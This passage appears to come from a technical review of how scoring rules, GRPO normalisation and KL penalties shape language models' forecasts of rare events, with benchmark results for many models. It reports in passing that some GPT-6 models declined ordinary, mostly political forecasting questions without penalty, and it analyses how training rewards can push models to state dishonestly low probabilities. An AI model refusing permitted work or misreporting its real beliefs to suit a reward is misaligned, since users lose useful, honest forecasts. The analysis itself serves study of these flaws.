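The weight is highest at q = 12.5% and falls to zero as q approaches zero. The table compares this weight with those of the other beta reward and the quadratic rule, all scaled to add up to 1 over the whole range.

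| Rule | Weight at 0.1% | At 1% | At 12.5% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.07 | 0.67 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| Beta(8,8) | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.01 | 3.1 |

On this scale, Beta(2,8) gives less weight than the quadratic rule to every probability below about 1.5%. The quadratic reward in the experiment had twice the total weight, which raised that threshold to about 3.6% in training. For an event with a true chance of 1%, stating 0.1% loses about a seventh as much under Beta(2,8) as under that quadratic reward. The weight of Beta(2,8) peaks at a probability of about one in eight and is small for the rare events that this report covers.

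Other beta rules can emphasise probabilities below 1%. If the first parameter is below 1, the weight rises as the probability approaches zero, instead of falling as it does under Beta(2,8). A very large second parameter moves the peak close to zero. The weight of Beta(2,1000), for example, peaks at about 0.1%. Among the five rewards, only the log rule, a limiting case of the beta family, gives such small probabilities extra weight. The modest results for Beta(2,8) are therefore not evidence against giving rare events more weight.

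Beta(8,8) is more informative, even though nobody would choose it for forecasting disasters. It puts almost all its weight near even odds, so calling a 10% event impossible lowers the expected score only about 1/34,000 as much as stating 0.4 for a fair coin. The spherical rule's ratio is similar, 1/27,000, for calling a one-in-a-thousand event impossible. Beta(8,8) therefore penalizes this error on 10% events about as weakly as the spherical rule does on one-in-a-thousand events, and 10% events are common enough to show up in a test set of 965 questions.

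The Beta(8,8) model had the worst calibration of the five, although its error fell from 0.110 before training to 0.095. On the Beta(2,8) score, which emphasises probabilities around 12%, it did slightly worse than the untrained model (−0.1093 against −0.1067). It also did worse when Turtel and colleagues used a single forecast or the median of five. This would be expected if training fails to correct forecasts, or even disturbs them, where the reward has hardly any weight. However, this was a single training run, and the model's very long responses suggest that something else may also have gone wrong. Still, training with the quadratic and spherical rules could affect one-in-a-thousand forecasts in the same way, and ordinary test sets would not reveal it.

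### Why most trainers choose the quadratic rule

Most other forecasting studies have trained with a single rule, usually the quadratic. *FutureWorld* (2026), a system that trains agents on real events as they resolve, uses the quadratic rule, as does *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe from Thinking Machines. Researchers who give a reason beyond the rule being proper usually say that bounded rewards make training more stable.

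The most direct evidence for this comes from *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions and found that training was more stable with the quadratic reward than with the log reward. The post suggests that bounded rewards make updates less variable, but it gives no figures for the comparison.

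The explanation is plausible. Suppose one rollout gives an event a probability of 0.001, another gives it 0.02, and the event happens. Their rewards differ by 3.0 under the log rule and by 0.04 under the quadratic rule. An occasional update of that size could disrupt training, but it is also the main way a log reward can teach a model not to dismiss unlikely events. A trainer who chooses the quadratic rule for stability gives up most of that signal. That choice may not always be necessary, since Turtel and colleagues trained four models with a log reward limited at 0.001 and report no collapse.

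Mantic's model described several scenarios, each with a distribution over when the event might happen, and software used them to calculate the probability that it would happen before the deadline. This could help with rare events, because the model doesn't have to choose between familiar round numbers like 0 and 1%. Mantic reports that the model gained 7 points on a rescaled log score when it had these tools and Mantic's research summaries, and 3 points without either. The post does not separate the effects of the two aids or give results for small probabilities.

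### What happened to low forecasts

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, looked more closely at extreme forecasts. They used the quadratic reward to train a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts on the test questions were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When they dropped group normalisation, the share fell to 7.9%. In a later run with about 100,000 additional questions and penalties for gibberish, the share was 13.1%, and many forecasts that had been close to 0 were higher.

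One of the questions was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. The model trained with standard GRPO reasoned that the probability was "extremely low, almost zero" but then answered 0.000, which left out the small chance its reasoning had allowed for. Even without the distortion from normalisation, the quadratic reward would have penalised that omission very little. The shares of extreme forecasts don't show how many were dishonest, though, because some events do have a chance of less than 10%.

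The same team compared its best system, which combined seven forecasts, with the market's prices. The system's advantage was largest when prices implied a 50% to 65% chance of the more likely outcome. The advantage was about zero when prices implied a chance above 80%, meaning the other outcome was unlikely. The team suggests that prices may have reflected newer information in those cases.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that low confidence caused a different problem in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They asked a model open-ended questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, and the model gave one answer with a probability that it was right. They first used the reward of Damani and colleagues, which is one point for a correct answer minus the quadratic penalty. After this training, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero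 on about 40% of the questions.

The quadratic rule's flatness near zero explains why. If the model's best guess has a chance p of being right and it says so honestly, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. An honest guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.0025 on average, and one with a 1% chance earns 0.0001. "Unknown" never earns more on average than an honest guess, but the difference is so small that the reward gives the model little incentive to look for a good guess.

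Chandak and colleagues added a second reward of 1 for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward of the 5% guess to 0.0525. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved without worsening the confidence score. The second reward can't help with a yes/no forecast, because the model doesn't choose the event and there is no guess to reward. Chandak and colleagues used the quadratic rule alone for their yes/no questions.

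### The log reward and errors in the outcomes

Lightning Rod Labs has used both rules. It trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with the log reward on 5,120 questions. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), which reports the experiment, argues that heavy penalties for confident mistakes and lighter ones for uncertain forecasts help calibrate the model. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10 and its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179.

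Always answering 50% would earn a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.693. Before training, the model did slightly better than this on the Brier score but worse on the log score, at −0.721. This suggests that it made some very confident mistakes, which the log score penalizes more heavily than the Brier score does. Training raised the log score to −0.574. As in the five-rule comparison, the paper limits forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999 and doesn't break the results down by probability.

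Both studies also used another language model to judge, from later news, whether each event had happened. *Future-as-Label* treats the judge's mistakes as noise and tries to reduce them by discarding unclear cases. A few mistakes make little difference for ordinary questions, but for a rare event they raise the forecast that has the best expected score under any proper rule. A trainer who wants honest forecasts of very small risks therefore needs a judge whose false alarms are rarer than the events.

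### Training on less common events

The other studies from Lightning Rod Labs cover corporate risks and supply chains. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*, used the quadratic reward to train a model on risks that American companies had described in official filings. The questions covered routine matters, such as new share buybacks, as well as many events that sound unlikely, such as a new law forcing a betting company to close its operations in a state. Overall, 33% of the events happened. Calibration error fell from 0.142 to 0.029, but again no results were reported for the least likely events.

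In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) worked with the rarest events of any of these studies. They used the log rule as the reward to train GPT-OSS-120B to forecast whether an index of supply disruption for a country or product would jump by more than one standard deviation in the next month. Such jumps occurred in 14.9% of the 4,972 training cases and 10.4% of the 452 test cases.

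Training reduced the Brier score from 0.143 to 0.079, compared with 0.095 for a constant forecast of 14.9%. It also improved the ranking of risks. Of the tenth of cases to which the model gave the highest probabilities, 35% were disruptions, up from 13% before training, or about 16 of 46 cases instead of 6.

Calibration error fell from 0.174 to 0.053, but the constant forecast would have had an error of only about 0.045, the difference between 14.9% and 10.4%. The fall was large mainly because the untrained model had badly misjudged how often disruptions happen overall. A language model that checked the reasoning found explicit references to a base rate in 9% of responses before training and 50% after. Xu and colleagues warn that rewards based only on outcomes may, in some set-ups, encourage models to rely on base rates. Here the trained model had clearly learned more than the base rate,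 since it ranked the risks much better than before. For rarer events, though, a model would have less evidence to learn from, and it would be harder to improve on a forecast that repeats the base rate.

This set-up could be extended to rare events without new data by asking about larger jumps. If monthly changes followed a normal distribution, a rise of more than three standard deviations would occur about 0.13% of the time. Only about seven of the 4,972 training cases would then count as disruptions, compared with about 740 under the original definition. Getting 740 disruptions at that rate would take more than half a million cases.

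## Experiments on the training algorithm

Standard GRPO divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues left out this step, called group normalisation, when they compared five scoring rules. When the step is included, most of the differences between the rules disappear, and all the rules tend to lower small probabilities.

### Groups of two

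Suppose a trainer samples two rollouts for a question, and one states a lower probability than the other. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The rollout with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however close the rewards were.

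Under the quadratic, log and spherical rules alike, the lower report earns more when the event doesn't happen and less when it does. Its expected advantage is therefore

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

This formula doesn't depend on the scoring rule or the size of the two reports. For a one-in-a-thousand event, the lower report has an expected advantage of 0.998, even if it is 0 and the other is an honest 0.001. Without the division, the quadratic rule would favour the honest report by a millionth of a point. Normalisation therefore makes a proper rule behave much like the naive linear reward.

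### Larger groups

The same thing happens less completely in larger groups. One example is the earlier group of eight rollouts under the quadratic rule, with two reports of 0.02, four of 0.05 and two of 0.20, if the evidence supports 0.10.

| Report | Expected advantage without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.0011 | +0.51 |
| 0.05 | +0.0029 | +0.44 |
| 0.20 | −0.0047 | −1.39 |

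Without normalisation, only the reports of 0.05, the closest to the truth, become more likely. With normalisation, the reports of 0.02 gain the most. Normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.017 when the event doesn't happen and 0.124 when it does. This multiplies the updates from non-events by about 60 and those from events by only about 8.

Ye and colleagues prove a general result for very large groups. They take the honest probability of each outcome, divide it by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Each normalised update favours these adjusted probabilities over the honest ones. For a yes/no event, the target is

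target odds = p/(1 − p) × (σ₀ + ε)/(σ₁ + ε),

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations when the event does and doesn't happen, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The weight function shows what this does to small probabilities. Suppose the reports lie close to some value m, with standard deviation s. Under any proper rule, the reward rises with q at the rate (1 − q)w(q) if the event happens and falls at the rate qw(q) if it doesn't. So σ₁ is about (1 − m)w(m)s and σ₀ is about m × w(m)s. In the ratio, both w and s cancel, which leaves

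target odds ≈ honest odds × currently stated odds.

The rule has dropped out altogether. The table shows the target for a model that starts by stating the honest probability.

| Honest probability | Target after normalisation |
|---|---|
| 40% | 31% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% |

As the model moves towards its target, its stated odds fall and the target falls with them. For a 1% event, the target odds are always 99 times lower than the odds the model currently states, so the reports keep falling until they reach the lowest value that the format allows. Once every rollout in a group states that value, all the rewards are equal and the group produces no update, even if the event happens. (Risk aversion, by contrast, raises the stated odds of a rare event.)

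This result is derived, and nobody has measured the effect at 1% or below. The derivation assumes that all the rollouts have the same evidence, that their reports are close together and above any floor, and that ε is negligible. It gives the direction of the next update, but not necessarily where a whole training run ends. In a group of any size whose reports are close together, a rollout's expected advantage is (1 − 2p) times its distance below the group average, measured in standard deviations.

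The constant ε, which Ye and colleagues set to 0.000001, can slow the fall. If reports are around 1% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, σ₀ under the quadratic rule is about 0.0001, so ε has little effect. If reports have fallen to around 0.01%, with a standard deviation of about the same size, σ₀ is only 0.00000002, much smaller than ε. For a 1% event, the target is then about half the current report instead of a hundredth of it. Under the log rule, σ₀ would still be about 100 times ε, so ε would barely slow the fall. A much larger ε would bring the target back towards the honest probability, but only by making the normalisation ineffective.

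### A test with known probabilities

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested normalisation on 10,000 yes/no questions that they created in 20 categories. They drew a true probability for each category at random between 0 and 1, so they knew the correct prediction for every question. In place of a language model, they used a table that chose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. The reward was the log rule.

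They compared standard GRPO with three algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation: GRPO without normalisation, RLOO (which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group), and PPO (which learns to predict the average reward).

| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic questions | ECE, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without normalisation | 0.002 | 0.036 |
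| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

After training with standard GRPO, the model's forecasts were 0.01 for every category with a true probability below one half and 0.99 for every category above it, as expected from the derivation. These extreme forecasts account for the size of the error. True probabilities below one half average about 0.25, so forecasts of 0.01 are too low by about 0.24 on average, and forecasts of 0.99 are too high by the same amount. Accuracy was 75% under all four algorithms, because a forecast of 0.01 falls on the same side of one half as a forecast of 0.4, so a trainer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

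Bereket and Leskovec also estimated the advantages under different mixtures of reports. When the reports were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, normalisation caused almost no distortion. Distortion appeared once the reports gathered around the true probability, and it grew as the reports became more extreme. They calculated a similar pattern for the quadratic rule but didn't train a model on that reward.

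### Predicting gene experiments

The second column of the table shows results for a real language model, Qwen3-4B. Each prompt described an experiment that reduces one gene's activity, and the model output a probability, from 1% to 99%, that this would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The outcomes came from published laboratory data. Each group had four rollouts, and the reward was again the log rule.

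Models trained with the other algorithms ranked the experiments slightly better than the model trained with standard GRPO, and accuracy was again nearly the same for all four. The reward on validation data began to fall early in the standard GRPO run, but Bereket and Leskovec let the run continue to see where the forecasts would settle. Someone monitoring that reward could have stopped training sooner. With rare events and a quadratic reward, the drop would be much harder to notice, because lowering a forecast from an honest 1% to 0 worsens the average score by only 0.0001.

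Strong effects, or "hits", are rare for most of these patterns, but Bereket and Leskovec built a balanced dataset with equal numbers of hits and non-hits because they were mainly interested in how the algorithms behave. The experiment therefore provides little direct evidence about rare events. By the derivation above, normalisation distorts forecasts least when the honest probability is near one half, so it would probably have distorted them more with hits at their natural frequency. Balancing also changes which forecasts are honest. If 1% of real experiments produce a hit, a model calibrated on the balanced data would overstate the odds of a hit 99-fold.

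### Normalisation in news forecasting

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues reported the most direct test on real events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, using either the quadratic or the log reward, each with and without normalisation. The runs in each pair used the same data, 16 rollouts per question and the same other settings. After 39 training steps, they collected 3,188 forecasts from each model. Their Brier score adds the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

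| Reward | Normalisation | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Unusable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Quadratic | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731, so training with normalisation made the forecasts worse. Changing the scoring rule made much less difference than removing normalisation. Without normalisation, the two rewards gave Brier scores 0.014 apart, whereas normalisation added about 0.09 to the score under either reward.

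The scores in the table count an unusable forecast as the worst possible one, which exaggerates the gap for the quadratic pair. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which both models gave usable forecasts, and normalisation still significantly worsened both scores. The normalised models chose the right outcome about as often as the others but stated higher confidence, and most of the worsening came from poorer calibration. The significance tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs, and each setting appears to have had only one run.

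These results don't isolate small probabilities, because the calibration analysis again used ten wide bins. The questions also had about eight possible outcomes on average, and with more than two outcomes, normalisation can either sharpen or flatten a forecast. Ye and colleagues prove that it sharpens a forecast when likelier outcomes have smaller reward spreads, but that condition may not hold.

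For example, suppose an election has two front-runners with honest chances of 50% and 49%, and an outsider with 1%. Half of the rollouts give the first candidate 60% and half give 40%. All of them give the outsider between 0.95% and 1.05%, and the second candidate the rest. Under the log rule, rewards vary about four times as much when a front-runner wins as when the outsider does, so the formula gives the outsider a target of 4% instead of the honest 1%. Training with a normalised reward may therefore make a model overstate the chances of some rare outcomes in questions with many options, even though it makes the model understate them in yes/no questions.

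### Other training settings

Many trainers add a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model's output moves away from what the original model would write. In theory, the best trained model states each q with a probability proportional to the original model's probability of stating it times e^(expected reward/β), where β is the size of the penalty. Bereket and Leskovec used β = 0.001, and Ye and colleagues used no KL penalty.

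Even a penalty that small can keep the model close to its original answers about rare events. When the evidence supports a probability of 0.001, training with the quadratic rule multiplies the odds that the model states 0.001 rather than 0.01 by only 1.08, and rather than 0 by only 1.001. If the original model preferred 0 or 0.01, the trained model will too. The log rule multiplies the odds of 0.001 over 0.01 by about 840, and over 0.0001 by about four. The quadratic rule does work for a fair coin, where it multiplies the odds of 0.5 over 0.4 by 22,000.

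Clipping limits how far the probability of a token can move while a trainer reuses one batch of rollouts for several updates. It seems to do little harm. Bereket and Leskovec used each synthetic batch ten times with a very tight limit, and the calibration error of GRPO without normalisation rose only from 0.002 to 0.005. Gao and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, clipping doesn't change where training on the average update settles. Neither result rules out a downward bias when events are rare. Training then rarely follows the average update, because most batches contain no event and produce small changes that clipping leaves alone, while the occasional event requires a large correction that clipping may cut short.

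Penalties for unreadable answers can interfere with normalisation in the opposite direction. Suppose 15 rollouts state about 1%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and one gives an unreadable answer that scores −1 under the quadratic rule. If the event doesn't happen, the unreadable answer scores far below the rest and raises the standard deviation of the scores to 0.24. If the event happens, the readable answers also score about −0.98, and the standard deviation is only 0.011. Normalisation divides by these standard deviations, so the target for an honest 1% becomes about 19%. Without normalisation, the unreadable answer would only shift the group average, which affects all the readable reports equally.

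### Training on the loss directly

Sampling still adds noise when normalisation is removed. Once a trainer knows whether an event happened, they can calculate the reward for every possible report, but reinforcement learning uses only the reports in the sampled rollouts. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that the average update to a stated value is proportional to how often the model already states it. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers to maths questions had a stated confidence below 50%. When they trained one of these models by reinforcement learning, its stated confidence remained concentrated on a few values.

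The same problem applies to probabilities that a model rarely states, such as 0.001. If a model writes 0.001 in one response out of 10,000, a group of 16 rollouts has a 0.16% chance of including it. Wang and colleagues address this by first fine-tuning the model on examples with a wide range of confidence levels. They build each target partly from the model's success rate over 50 attempts at a question, so the smallest target above 0 is 1%. As it stands, the method therefore can't teach a model to write 0.001.

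Another remedy is to calculate the loss from the model's own probabilities for each possible report, without sampling one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this in *ConfTuner*. Their model answers a question and then assigns a probability to each confidence level from 0 to 100. If qᵢ is the probability of level i, N is the highest level, and y is 1 for a correct answer, the loss is

Σ qᵢ(y − i/N)².

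The tokenized Brier score is the average quadratic penalty over all the reports the model might make, so a single example adjusts every confidence level at once. Training with this score on 2,000 examples took about four minutes and reduced the calibration error of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 0.28 to 0.11, averaged over five sets of questions.

Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model always states the allowed level nearest to the true probability. On a scale of whole percentages, that level is 0 for any probability below 0.5%. Two of their three models used a scale from 0 to 9, on which 0 is the best answer for anything below about 5.6%. Alternating between levels doesn't help. For a one-in-a-thousand event, a model that states 1% a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise is right on average, but its expected loss exceeds that of stating the true probability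 by nine times as much as if it always stated 0. A finer scale would allow smaller nonzero answers, but the average update to each level is the same as in reinforcement learning, so levels that the model seldom uses would still change slowly.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, replace the confidence scale with two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. They read the confidence from the relative probability of the two tokens, which can take any value between 0 and 1. They train the confidence directly with a quadratic loss and still use reinforcement learning for the reasoning and the answer.

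The choice of scoring rule also matters for this kind of model. If the model states a probability of 0.001 and the event happens, the gradient with respect to the log odds of the report has a magnitude of 0.999 under the log loss and 0.002 under the quadratic loss. The log loss gradient never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however small the stated probability, which removes much of the case for bounded rewards and floors.

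Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, combine the log and quadratic losses for a model they designed to route court documents. The model returns probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing any text. They argue that the log loss strongly corrects confident mistakes, while the quadratic loss keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating. With equal weights, however, the combined rule puts 167 times as much weight on errors at a probability of 0.001 as at 0.5. Near zero, it therefore behaves almost exactly like the log rule, including in its sensitivity to mislabelled rare events.

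They also show that one common form of reinforcement learning is a noisy version of direct training. If a model samples an option and receives 1 or 0 for being right or wrong, minus the probability it gave that option, the average update is exactly half the update from the quadratic loss. Reinforcement learning is still necessary when the trainer learns only whether the chosen option was right, as when a document goes to one department and nobody finds out which other department could have handled it. In forecasting, the outcome determines the score of every possible report, so a trainer could use direct loss for the final probability and reinforcement learning for the search and reasoning before it, though this would not make the outcomes themselves less noisy.

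## How existing models state small probabilities

Most people who ask a language model for a probability use a commercial model whose developer has disclosed little about the training reward. Researchers can still compare such a model's answers with outcomes, market prices or expert estimates. Few of these comparisons include probabilities below 5%, but the comparisons reveal patterns in the models' answers that would distort smaller probabilities.

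### Round numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer test questions and give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Between 89% and 97% of the answers were multiples of five.

The confidence levels the models gave most often also understated the chance of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% on 68% of the questions, but 21% of those answers were wrong. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95%, and 15% of those answers were wrong. A model that nearly always gives multiples of five will seldom state a chance of error between 0 and 5%.

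Unusual scales weakened the models' habit of answering in multiples of five but did not remove it. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of five still made up 71% to 83% of answers. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of answers fell clearly outside the permitted range. Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better. This scale would be a poor choice for rare events, because the smallest nonzero answer would be 5%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses an even coarser format, offering models ten phrases, the lowest of which, "No chance", covers 0 to 10%.

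Nobody appears to have compared percentages, decimals, odds and "1 in N" on the same rare events. "1 in N" might do best, since rounding would distort probabilities less in that format. Neighbouring values in the series 1 in 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 differ by at most a factor of 2.5, so rounding a probability in that range to the nearest one would change it by a factor of about 1.6 at most. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a finding that people round too, with ordinary forecasters favouring multiples of 10% and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) favouring steps of 1%.

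Models' answers also vary when the same prompt is repeated. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), the standard deviation across repeats averaged about 0.10. Telling the models that squared error would determine their score moved the answers by about 0.12. With that much variation, two answers to the same prompt would typically differ by 0.14, so the shift may be mostly noise. Only Llama's shift, at 0.22, was clearly larger. The experiment is close to the test suggested by the urn study, but without a known probability it can't show whether explaining the scoring rule made the answers more or less honest.

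### How often unlikely events happen

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market, and reported the results for each tenth of the probability scale. The table shows the lowest tenth.

| Model | Forecasts below 10% | Average forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 5.4% | 19.4% |
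| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 4.8% | 20.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 38 | 4.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 3.9% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3.0% | 0% |

Every model except GPT-5.2, which had only one forecast, understated the probability of these events, by factors of about 4 to 9. Seven of Claude's 36 events happened. If its forecasts had been right and the questions independent, the chance of seven or more would have been only 0.3%. DeepSeek's result could more easily be luck.

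GPT-5.2's lack of low forecasts probably comes from misreading the prompt, which asked for a yes/no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave 104 forecasts above 90%, and only 34% of those events happened, but 65% of its yes/no answers were right. It seems to have often reported its confidence in "no" instead. Nel treats these high forecasts as overconfidence. Other models may have made the same mistake on some questions, but it would seldom produce a forecast below 10%, so it probably affects the table less than it affects the high forecasts.

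Other studies found smaller errors for low probabilities. Lu tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and o3, on 464 Metaculus questions and gave them recent news summaries. The models were fairly well calibrated below 10% and overconfident mainly about likely events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 23 models on 1,367 events. The best- and worst-calibrated models differed most below 10% and above 90%, and the best, OpenAI's o3, was almost always right in those ranges. But Yang and colleagues showed every model the current market prices, so a good low forecast could be little more than a copy of the traders' estimate. Nel's prompt contained only the question and its description, which may partly explain the difference in errors.

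None of these studies reports how often models state probabilities below 1%, or how often such events then happen.

### Newer models and market prices

More recent benchmarks show better forecasts overall. In October 2026, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and five open-weight models on 287 questions. With access to an archive and filtered web search, the leading models matched Polymarket's prices on the 54 questions linked to that market. The two GPT-6 models declined some questions, mostly political ones. Each model's score covered only the questions it answered, so declining carried no penalty.

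Wang, Wang and Deng measure accuracy with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index for ForecastBench in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. At the time, superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best models 67.9. They describe the index as strictly proper, which is nearly true for an average over many questions. On a single question, however, the square root cancels the square and leaves 100 × (1 − |q − y|), which is the naive linear reward scaled by 100. Rewarding each forecast with its own Brier Index would therefore teach a model to give every rare event a probability of zero.

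Market prices are an imperfect measure of small probabilities. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) reviews evidence that betting odds tend to exaggerate the chances of longshots, including a study of more than 20,000 horse races. A model that assigns a longshot a lower probability than the market does may therefore be more accurate.

The choice of questions can also mislead. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that all 12 models it tested did worse than Polymarket's prices. It excluded events whose actual outcome the market already priced as nearly certain. That filter makes sense for testing research skills, but it would ruin a study of small probabilities. Suppose the market correctly gives 1,000 events a 1% chance each, and ten happen. If 99% counts as nearly certain, the filter removes the 990 that didn't happen and keeps the ten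 that did, so every 1% forecast left in the data looks badly wrong.

Some benchmarks have models forecast a range instead of the chance of a single event. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), models forecast quantities in FreeCiv, a computer strategy game, and in historical US measles outbreaks. Each forecast included a level that the outcome should exceed at most 25% of the time. In game forecasts 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded that level 55.8% of the time on average. In measles forecasts 20 weeks ahead, they exceeded it 82.3% of the time, so the models badly understated the chance of a large outbreak.

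More capable models don't necessarily avoid such errors. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that they detected growth more precisely and raised their upper estimates further. This helped when outcomes were high, but hurt in the more common cases where outcomes stayed near the middle. Scoring only one conventional threshold would not reveal the problem, so the paper recommends the log score or Brier scores at several high thresholds. These results concern chances of 10% to 25%, and a model could make quite different errors when the chance is one in a thousand.

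### Risk in words

Models often describe a risk in words rather than numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a whole number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions of probability. The models ranked the expressions as people do, but most assigned higher probabilities to "unlikely" and "improbable" than people did. The list had no expression between "very unlikely" and "impossible", where most catastrophic risks fall.

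In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026), nine models received samples from a simulated prediction about a subject such as a flood, a cancer or a restaurant, and chose one of seven phrases to describe the likelihood. Most models usually chose the same phrase when the prompt was repeated, and GPT-5.4 always did.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' calibration score measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher probabilities, with a deduction for phrases it never uses. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, the two Qwen3 models scored 0.78 and 0.70, and the rest scored lower. A model could score well and still exaggerate every risk, so the researchers also compared the phrases with published numerical ranges. All nine models tended to overstate likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only one percentage point on average. High stakes had no systematic effect.

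The lowest likelihood in the experiment was 5%, so the overall tendency may not hold for rare events. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one source of the published ranges, reserves "exceptionally unlikely" for probabilities below 1%. Even GPT-5.4, the best model, used that phrase at least once, understating the risk of an event that was at least 5% likely.

### Small errors and smaller risks

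*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) imitates the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons, and revise. One language model plays five experts with different backgrounds. To check calibration, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. Across three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had calibration errors between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points.

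Errors of that size are small for success rates of 20% or 60%, but too large to show whether a panel can state a risk of 0.1% accurately. For such a risk, a panel that stated 0 would be off by only 0.1 points, and one that stated 1.7% would be off by 1.6 points, the smallest error reported, while exaggerating the risk 17-fold. An error of 4.1 points allows a 42-fold exaggeration. The published errors are also averages over ten wide bins, and two of the three benchmarks have only 40 tasks, so the lowest possible success rate above zero on them is 2.5%.

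Lorenz and Fritz then compared the panels with human experts. In one earlier study, two groups of experts had estimated the chance that someone with AI help could develop working malware. The two groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 differed from the first group by 5.0 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. Agreement was worse for distant or open-ended quantities. For the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2050 under high warming, both models gave a median of about 65 mm, compared with 120 mm for the human experts.

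In a study of ransomware by Lorenz and Fritz, the wording of a question made a large difference to the answers. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. When asked about the amount paid, four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of these figures, $165,000. A risk model that multiplied this by 30% again would understate the expected loss more than threefold. When Lorenz and Fritz made it explicit that they were asking only about victims who pay, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median.

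### The chance of catastrophe

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same survey question, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0 to 70%.

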